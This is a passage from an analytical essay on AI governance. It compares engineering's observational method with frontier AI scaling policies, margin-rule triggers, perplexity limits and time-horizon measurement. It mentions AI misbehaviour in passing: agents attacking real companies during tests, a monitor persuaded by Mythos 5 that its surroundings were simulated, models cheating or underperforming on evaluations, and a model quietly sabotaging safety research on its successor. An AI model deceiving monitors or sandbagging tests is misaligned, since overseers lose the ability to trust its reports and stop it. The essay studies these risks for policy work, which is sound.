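Perplexity does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, so reinforcement learning, the second stage, can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining score. Kaplan, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compared older OpenAI models on a combined score for general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

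Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, though it might be extremely capable.

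A developer could also sabotage the score more subtly, by making only a few predictions worse. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 1/2, for a log-perplexity of 0.69, which is inside the range that Pachocki expects to be transformative. Its developer then trains it to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. The score rises to 0.82, worse than the scores of OpenAI's best existing models, while the other 99 predictions stay as good as before. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model to recover hidden abilities. They are less sure that anyone could always tell a trick from a change in training that a company made for good reasons.

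Honestly reported scores are not directly comparable either. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 and treats it as one token, the perplexity is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, the perplexity is 2, although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of the discrepancy. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a common set of test texts.

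Third, Kaplan argues that limiting pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues warn that these discoveries would pile up unused. Capabilities could then jump if a rival stole them or developers lifted the limit.

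In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capability of open models at a given perplexity grew about half as fast as capability at the frontier of open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at best roughly halve v in the margin rule and double the time available for a response. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if companies moved their effort to unrestricted methods.

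### A dispute over the critical observation

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to measure, as Anthropic and METR found when they tried to assess automated research.

Lorica notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also be measured early, before reinforcement learning has given the model most of its practical skills, so a limit based on it could leave more time to respond.

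Engineers face a similar choice when they monitor a wall. Total movement is easy to measure, but at Nicoll Highway it was misleading without the wall's curvature and the strut forces. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. Larsen and colleagues also favour a perplexity limit as one part of a broader system, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. If several measures are used, a developer should have to stop when any one reaches its limit. If it had to stop only when all of them did, it could keep going by holding down the one that was easiest to manipulate.

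### Objections to state control

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies help write rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn this accusation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

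Existing state laws partly answer the charge that limits favor established companies, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A wait before using much stronger models would also mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. But the charge has some force against licensed testing. If Congress fixed the thresholds near today's frontier, a new company would have to pass tests that the leaders' earlier models never faced. A limit on perplexity and a limit on research speed would also slow different companies by different amounts, which is a good reason for someone other than the developers to choose the measure.

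Another objection is that rules vary from state to state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for one federal law that overrides state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. None of the three bills that Transformer compares would override stronger state laws. This means more paperwork for companies, but the state rules would still apply if federal rules were weak or late.

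Some opponents fear that domestic limits would let other countries take the lead. Amodei shares part of this concern and rejects a general pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down while the United States negotiates with China on safety and keeps its export controls. His plan depends on the United States having a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety, and on an agreement with China that does not yet exist in any detail.

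A government may also lack the expertise to judge the readings. At Mount Polley, ministry staff asked good questions but could not redo the engineers' calculations. Placing evaluators inside the companies is meant to solve this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily begun doing it. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator can report a bad result, but the company still decides whether to stop.

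### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit seeks to hold OpenAI liable after the event, so the state did not have to set a trigger level beforehand. A court can also judge the company's precautions as a whole, including ones that no statute lists.

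OpenAI's own account will probably matter in that judgement because it shows that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The public knows this largely because OpenAI published it, so a heavy penalty might discourage other companies from being as open. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem by requiring companies to disclose such facts.

The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to act before a regulator orders it to, and the SAFE AI draft would strengthen that reason. But the threat of liability did not prevent the collapse at Heathrow, where the contractor's fine was small compared with the cost of recovery. Perhaps no company could pay the full damages for harm on the scale that scaling policies describe. A lawsuit also requires someone to trace the harm to its source, which Hugging Face had not managed to do on its own.

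## Comparing the cases: does the method transfer to AI?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the observational method with AI scaling policies. The comparison below draws on two separate literatures. One consists of geotechnical papers and inquiry reports, and the other of AI policies, incident reports and the work of a few safety engineers. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) comes closest, as it compares AI policies with the engineering of aircraft controls and other critical systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses the safety case, which Google's framework calls for and which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965.

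Peck's steps transfer to AI fairly well, but the conditions that make them safe transfer much less well, least of all for the most dangerous abilities.

### Peck's eight steps in AI practice

In this table, "met" means that a leading developer has taken the step in at least one documented case, not that all developers do so routinely.

| Peck's step | AI practice | Verdict | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
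| 1. Explore the site in outline | Developers test models and analyse threats | Partly met | Anthropic's tests had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour in its 2026 security tests |
| 2. Assess the most probable and the most unfavourable conditions | Developers forecast progress but struggle to describe the worst case | Partly met | Pachocki expects transformative abilities from future models but does not know which |
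| 3. Base the design on a working hypothesis | Developers choose safeguards to suit a stated view of the model | Met | Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic assumed more danger than it could prove |
| 4. Choose what to measure and calculate the expected values | Tests and passing marks exist, but nobody can calculate what a new model should score | Partly met | The biological tests of Opus 4 |
| 5. Calculate the same values for the most unfavourable conditions | Developers publish no such figures | Unmet | Google's alert thresholds, which have a margin of unstated size |
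| 6. Prepare a response to every foreseeable deviation | Safeguards are ready at the lower levels and missing at the higher ones | Partly met | Opus 4 had its classifiers; Astra reached a level for which OpenAI had published no safeguards |
| 7. Measure, and work out the real conditions | Developers test at length, but the results are often ambiguous | Partly met | Opus 4.6, where a survey of 16 employees stood in for saturated tests |
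| 8. Change the design to fit | Developers alter training, access and safeguards | Met | Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic discarded three days of training |

Only the fifth step fails outright. This failure matters more than a single row suggests, because without a worst-case rate of change, the margin rule cannot be used to tell whether a trigger is early enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company policies against a list of good practices, and gave one policy a zero on whether it defined its risk thresholds in numbers. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the existing policies "grossly inadequate".

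Peck thought the sixth step essential. Developers do it well when the remedy is software they control, such as a classifier or a saved version of a model, but badly when the remedy is security against hostile states or an answer to an open research question.

Engineers do not always follow every step of the method either. The Heathrow team skipped the sixth, and Peck complained as early as 1962 about colleagues who did the same. Judging by the table, AI developers in 2026 seem to follow the method about as closely as engineers do on an average construction project, but they apply it to much larger hazards.

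### The four requirements

O'Brien and colleagues say their four requirements for safe use must hold under all foreseeable conditions, from the most probable to the worst credible.

The first requirement is a critical observation that engineers can obtain reliably and soon enough. AI developers can meet it more easily when they monitor what a model does than when they measure what it could do. OpenAI's detectors aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, but measuring ability is far slower. A common measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. One such measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Kinniment,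 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure. The requirement is therefore not met for the hazard of automated research.

Developers meet the second requirement, timely contingency measures, for hosted models. They can close an account, cut a model off from the internet or return to an earlier saved version within minutes to days. But they can't build defenses against state-backed thieves at short notice.

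The third requirement excludes cases where collapse could be sudden or progressive. Misuse by a novice unfolds slowly enough for someone to notice, but a developer loses all control of model weights as soon as they are stolen or published. Progressive collapse also has a plausible equivalent in AI, because a model that quietly distorted the safety research on its successor would make one failure lead to the next. Anthropic treats this as a real possibility in its sabotage reports.

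The last requirement is support from everyone involved, and O'Brien and colleagues include the regulator and the owners of neighbouring structures. London Underground accepted the forecast for its own tunnel before the Moorgate dig continued, but nobody asked Hugging Face whether it accepted the risk of OpenAI's tests.

O'Brien and colleagues note that the four are combinations of the first two, since all depend on seeing the trouble and being able to act on it in time. By that standard, the method suits one important use of AI fairly well, in which a developer widens access to a hosted model while watching for misuse by individuals. It does not suit publishing weights, defending them against states, or deciding when AI research has become automated.

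### Five kinds of failure

The engineering failures and the AI incidents fall into the same five groups.

| Failure | In the ground | In AI | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing hazard | The weak clay under Mount Polley | Agents attacking real companies during tests | Asking how failure could happen before choosing what to measure |
| An unreliable reading | The strut gauges at Nicoll Highway | A monitor that accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated | A second measurement of a different kind |
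| A moved threshold | The alarm level at Nicoll Highway, relaxed twice | Anthropic's automated-research threshold, redefined as its models approached it | Outside approval of any change |
| No power to stop | The doubts about the tunnel at Heathrow, which the contractor dismissed | The June alert at OpenAI, when staff had no clear rule for halting a test | A halt that follows automatically unless someone justifies continuing |
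| A contingency not ready | The rock for the buttress at Mount Polley | OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model | No next stage until the measure is in place |

A missing hazard is the worst of these, because the other precautions then address the wrong thing. Aviation has had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby write that all accidents of modern aircraft have come from faults in the safety requirements themselves, and none from a failure to check the system against them. On the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing's designers did not account for the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis the hardest part of the process, and think AI developers define the system too narrowly, as the model alone. The four Claude incidents support this view, since each began with a wrong network setting in another company's test.

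Outsiders can do only part of this analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier lab. It took each method only as far as public information allowed, because a full assessment would need operating data that developers do not publish.

People can also relax a threshold without rewriting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers that a careful person might have set in 2020: deceptive behaviour, an escape from containment in a toy example, and some ability to act independently. Models have since met or nearly met all three, and the essay concludes that developers should pause. These may have been poor triggers, since models passed them without catastrophe, but before the collapse the engineers at Nicoll Highway drew a similar conclusion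 from the large wall movements that other sections of the trench had survived.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster research. Cotra read METR's public assessment and thought the company had already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted text. When informed readers can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, it isn't safe to rely on that threshold alone to stop the work.

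### The margin rule when ability doubles

The wall in the basement example moved a fixed distance each day. AI ability has tended to multiply, so the margin has to be a ratio. Call the limit L, the trigger T, the response time R, and the time in which ability doubles d. During the response, ability grows by a factor of 2 to the power R/d, so the contingency measure is in time only if

T ≤ L / 2^(R/d).

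Suppose the limit for a dangerous ability is 100 on some scale, the ability doubles every 4 months, and the developer needs 9 months to build a missing safeguard. In 9 months the ability doubles 2.25 times, or grows almost fivefold, so the trigger has to be at about 21. If the developer needs only 3 months, the trigger can be at about 59. A slow developer therefore has to act when its model is at about a fifth of the limit, and almost everyone will think that is too early.

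Tests may also understate what a model can do. If they understate it by a factor of 1.5, a model whose true ability is 21 scores 14, so a developer who needs to act at a true ability of 21 has to act when the score reaches 14.

How fast does ability double in practice? METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalls that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks and human working times estimated by language models, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. Rerunning the rule gives these triggers, for a limit of 100:

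| Doubling time | 9-month response | The same, if tests understate ability 1.5 times | 3-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 41 | 27 | 74 |
| 5.8 months (slow end of the WeirdML range) | 34 | 23 | 70 |
| 4.8 months (WeirdML's central estimate) | 27 | 18 | 65 |
| 3.8 months (fast end of the range) | 19 | 13 | 58 |
| 2.4 months (the central estimate, halved) | 7 | 5 | 42 |

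The bottom row is included because progress may be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Shortening the response matters more when progress is faster. If this speedup halved the doubling time, a nine-month response would be close to useless, while a three-month response would still leave a workable trigger.

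The doubling time for a specific hazard can also change after a developer has set a trigger based on it. PulseAugur's *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits*, a page on a news aggregator, quotes a February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for cyberattacks was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the same forecasters had estimated a doubling time about twice as long. A developer with a nine-month response who set a trigger at 50 using the earlier estimate would have had to lower it to about 27 using the later one.

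### How good are the readings?

The rate at which AI ability grows is known more precisely than its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the central row of the table, a doubling time 10 per cent shorter lowers the trigger from 27 to 24, whereas an ability 2.3 times higher than measured lowers it to 12. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, so the measured ability could plausibly be too low by a factor of 1.5.

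Suppose the limit were a time horizon of 100 hours, an arbitrary figure. The trigger would be 27 hours, which is beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The developer could cautiously set the trigger at 16 hours instead, but frontier models had apparently already reached that level by May 2026, when METR published its figure for Claude Mythos Preview and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

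Measurements are imprecise even below the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. The WeirdML estimate for the same model is 37.7 hours. The first estimate is below the 27-hour trigger and the second is above it, so a trigger is meaningful only for the test on which the developer set it.

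Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured on short tasks may therefore not hold on long ones.

There is also evidence that such tests overstate what models can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those found at OpenAI and 41 times those found at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If the internal figures are the better guide to danger, the triggers in the table are too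 low and would stop work unnecessarily. But a company's daily work is messy and depends on context that a model lacks, and some attacks are more like a well-defined test. A developer has to choose a measure that resembles the hazard, and different hazards may well need different measures.

### Why jumps between models defeat the rule

A wall that moves from 25 mm to 45 mm must pass 30 mm on the way. A developer that tests only finished models can't count on seeing a similar intermediate level of ability, because it never measures ability between one model and the next.

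In the central case the trigger is 27, so a model scoring 26 does not set it off. Opus 4.6 had about 2.4 times the measured horizon of its predecessor, which was released two and a half months earlier. After a jump of that size, the next model would score 62. At a doubling time of 4.8 months, the limit would then be little more than three months away, but the developer needs nine. After a fourfold jump, the next model would score 104, so the first reading above the trigger would also be above the limit.

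The rule can absorb a jump if its size is known. Call the largest possible jump between tests k, and the factor by which tests understate ability u. Then

T ≤ L / (u × k × 2^(R/d)).

With u at 1.5 and k at 2.4, the trigger in the central case falls from 27 to about 8, or to 18 if the response takes three months. However, k is hard to estimate. Each of the last six record-holders in WeirdML's table beat the one before by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, but those models came from several companies, and a company watching only its own models may see larger steps. The figure of 2.4 is also uncertain because the range for Opus 4.6 is wide, and the next jump could be larger than any past one. In January 2026 Cotra thought there was only about a one-in-five chance that the best horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

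The developer can partly control k by testing during training and limiting how much more computing power goes into a model between tests, as Anthropic's first policy did with its fourfold rule. An excavation crew does the same when it stops at a planned depth to take readings.

### Is AI too different from soil?

The most basic objection is that nobody has a settled theory of how AI fails. Terzaghi had limited knowledge of each site, but he could use soil mechanics to interpret his readings. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* develops this point with a firsthand account of engineers who built a sensor to operate inside the sun's corona. They knew exactly what the sensor had to do and in what conditions, and their models predicted that it would work. They could not test it in the corona beforehand, yet it worked the first time. Nobody can write such an exact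 specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

Bloomfield and Rushby share much of the worry, but they also give the best reply to it. Engineers often make a poorly understood system safe by confining it to a region where they know it is harmless. A nuclear plant has limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and its protection system enforces them without detailed sensing of the core. A reader of the essay, drawing on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, similarly suggests specifying the outcomes to avoid, and the states in which they could happen, instead of everything the system should do.

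This works where a simple device can recognise the forbidden state, such as a training run that has reached the internet or model weights leaving a data centre too fast. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such guards in any company or national framework they examined. By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had some, so practice has moved closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's position. Such guards do not work for harm that looks like ordinary research. The essay's author also replies that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey even a rule as plain as not breaking the law.

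Another essay, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, argues that developers can "muddle through" to a good outcome even though deep understanding probably won't arrive in time. This may be right, but early success wouldn't confirm it, since the dam at Mount Polley stood through eight completed stages while its design relied on a mistaken theory of the foundations.

#### Models that react to the test

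Unlike clay, a model might behave better when it is being measured. Whether a gauge fails also does not depend on the consequences, so an engineer can expect the errors of many gauges to differ, whereas models with the same training might all mislead their testers in the same way.

A good engineer who doubts a gauge adds another kind of evidence, and AI testers can do the same. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which further raised METR's confidence. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Testers also have reason to include at least one check that does not depend on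 what a model writes, because the monitor accepted what Mythos 5 wrote.

#### Rivals

A contractor that stops digging loses money, but stopping doesn't make other excavations more dangerous. If an AI developer stops, however, a less careful competitor may release a similarly dangerous model first. Anthropic gave this as a reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause, and Peck's steps don't address it.

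Construction firms also compete, but in Singapore the building authority approves every firm's alarm levels, which keeps firms from undercutting each other on them. So the difference between the two fields lies less in the technology than in AI's lack of such an authority. As a step short of creating a regulator, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that developers and other bodies exchange their if-then plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning into a decision. The proposal follows examples from nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little because each bears the cost of its own preparation while the benefit is spread over everyone. Shared plans would speed up a joint response to an accident but would do less to stop a race, because a company can share its plan and still decline to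 follow it.

#### Releases that nobody can undo

Engineers apply the observational method only to what they can still alter, which excludes building an excavation's wall because that is irreversible. In AI, the method can likewise apply to access to a hosted model, but not to publishing weights, which is also irreversible.

Hosting a model helps only if someone is monitoring it and ready to act. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) described how a developer could prepare by choosing the triggers for restricting a released model, monitoring for them continuously, and setting thresholds that automatically alert people. If another company runs the servers, it and the developer need agreements on data and on who can intervene. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers monitored released models inconsistently and rarely to any common standard.

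#### Harm beyond the site

A late trigger on a London excavation usually results in cracked masonry, whereas the scaling policies address risks that could kill thousands of people who never agreed to them. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods cannot provide it. British Columbia's tailings dams fail at a rate of about one a year for every 600 dams, which would be intolerable for a hazard that deadly.

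The high-reliability essay puts the argument most sharply, by comparing AI to a bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere if it were large enough. Surviving tests at one-tenth and then two-tenths of the power would not show that the full-size bomb was safe. The author thinks capable AI systems will likewise at some point operate in a world unlike any test, with no second attempt. Critics in the comments answer that useful reliability can still come from narrower tasks, and that a developer will be running many copies of a model, so some can check others. The author concedes that this is better than nothing, but compares it to testing a car on a warm, dry track when people will drive it fast in freezing rain.

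A geotechnical engineer would probably accept the bomb example, since a hazard that gives no warning fails the third requirement. The closest AI equivalent of the tailings standard's rule for brittle dams is a safeguard that works even if the developer is wrong about what the model can do.

### A specification for staged deployment

A staged deployment would meet the method's own standard if the developer did the following.

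1. **Hazards.** List how the deployment could cause severe harm, including through its own tests, staff and suppliers, and have outsiders look for what is missing.
2. **Readings.** For each hazard, choose at least two different kinds of measurement. Before training, record the values expected and the worst credible ones.
3. **Trigger.** Set it with the full margin rule, using the fastest credible doubling time and the largest jump that the testing schedule allows.
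4. **Contingency.** Build the response before the stage begins, and find out how long it takes by rehearsing it.
5. **Stages.** Count testing and internal use as the first stage. Then widen hosted access step by step, and treat publication of the weights as a separate decision.
6. **Stopping.** At the trigger, work stops unless a reviewer with no stake in the schedule agrees that it may continue.
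7. **Revision.** Keep the old trigger in force until someone outside the company has approved a new one.
8. **Record.** Publish every trigger reached and how long the response took, including the late ones.

The last item would supply the kind of evidence that the published London and Singapore accounts lack.

The list is deliberately short because O'Brien and colleagues warn that extra instruments and competing sets of alarms can badly weaken the method. In Boston, engineers pushed tunnels beneath seven connected railway tracks. Ground movement had seven separate causes, but the engineers used a single set of green, amber and red trigger levels, based on how far the rails could move.

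O'Brien and colleagues also set out what engineers can try when a requirement fails. The two right-hand columns carry their advice over to AI:

| What fails | Remedy in the ground | Remedy for AI | If the remedy is not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable reading in time | Change the design, the building method or the instruments | Restrict what the model can reach, or build a test closer to the hazard | Treat the threshold as crossed |
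| The contingency is too slow | Change the sequence of work, or find a measure that is quicker to install | Automatic cut-offs, and smaller steps between models | Put the safeguard in place before the stage begins |
| Sudden or progressive collapse is possible | Strengthen the weak parts so that they bend before they break | Independent safeguards, so that the loss of one does not defeat the others | Do not rely on monitoring; if the deployment isn't safe without it, do not proceed |
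| Key parties do not support the method | Start more cautiously, and appoint an expert panel | Give outside reviewers full access and the power to refuse | Do not begin the stage |

The requirements in the right-hand column would be hard to meet. A developer whose tests have saturated would have to treat the threshold as crossed and, if it lacked the matching safeguards, wait until it had them. Anthropic feared being in a similar position when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and decided it could not promise to wait alone. A developer could adopt most of the specification now, but competition would probably lead it to abandon the obligation to wait unless a regulator imposed the same obligation on other developers.
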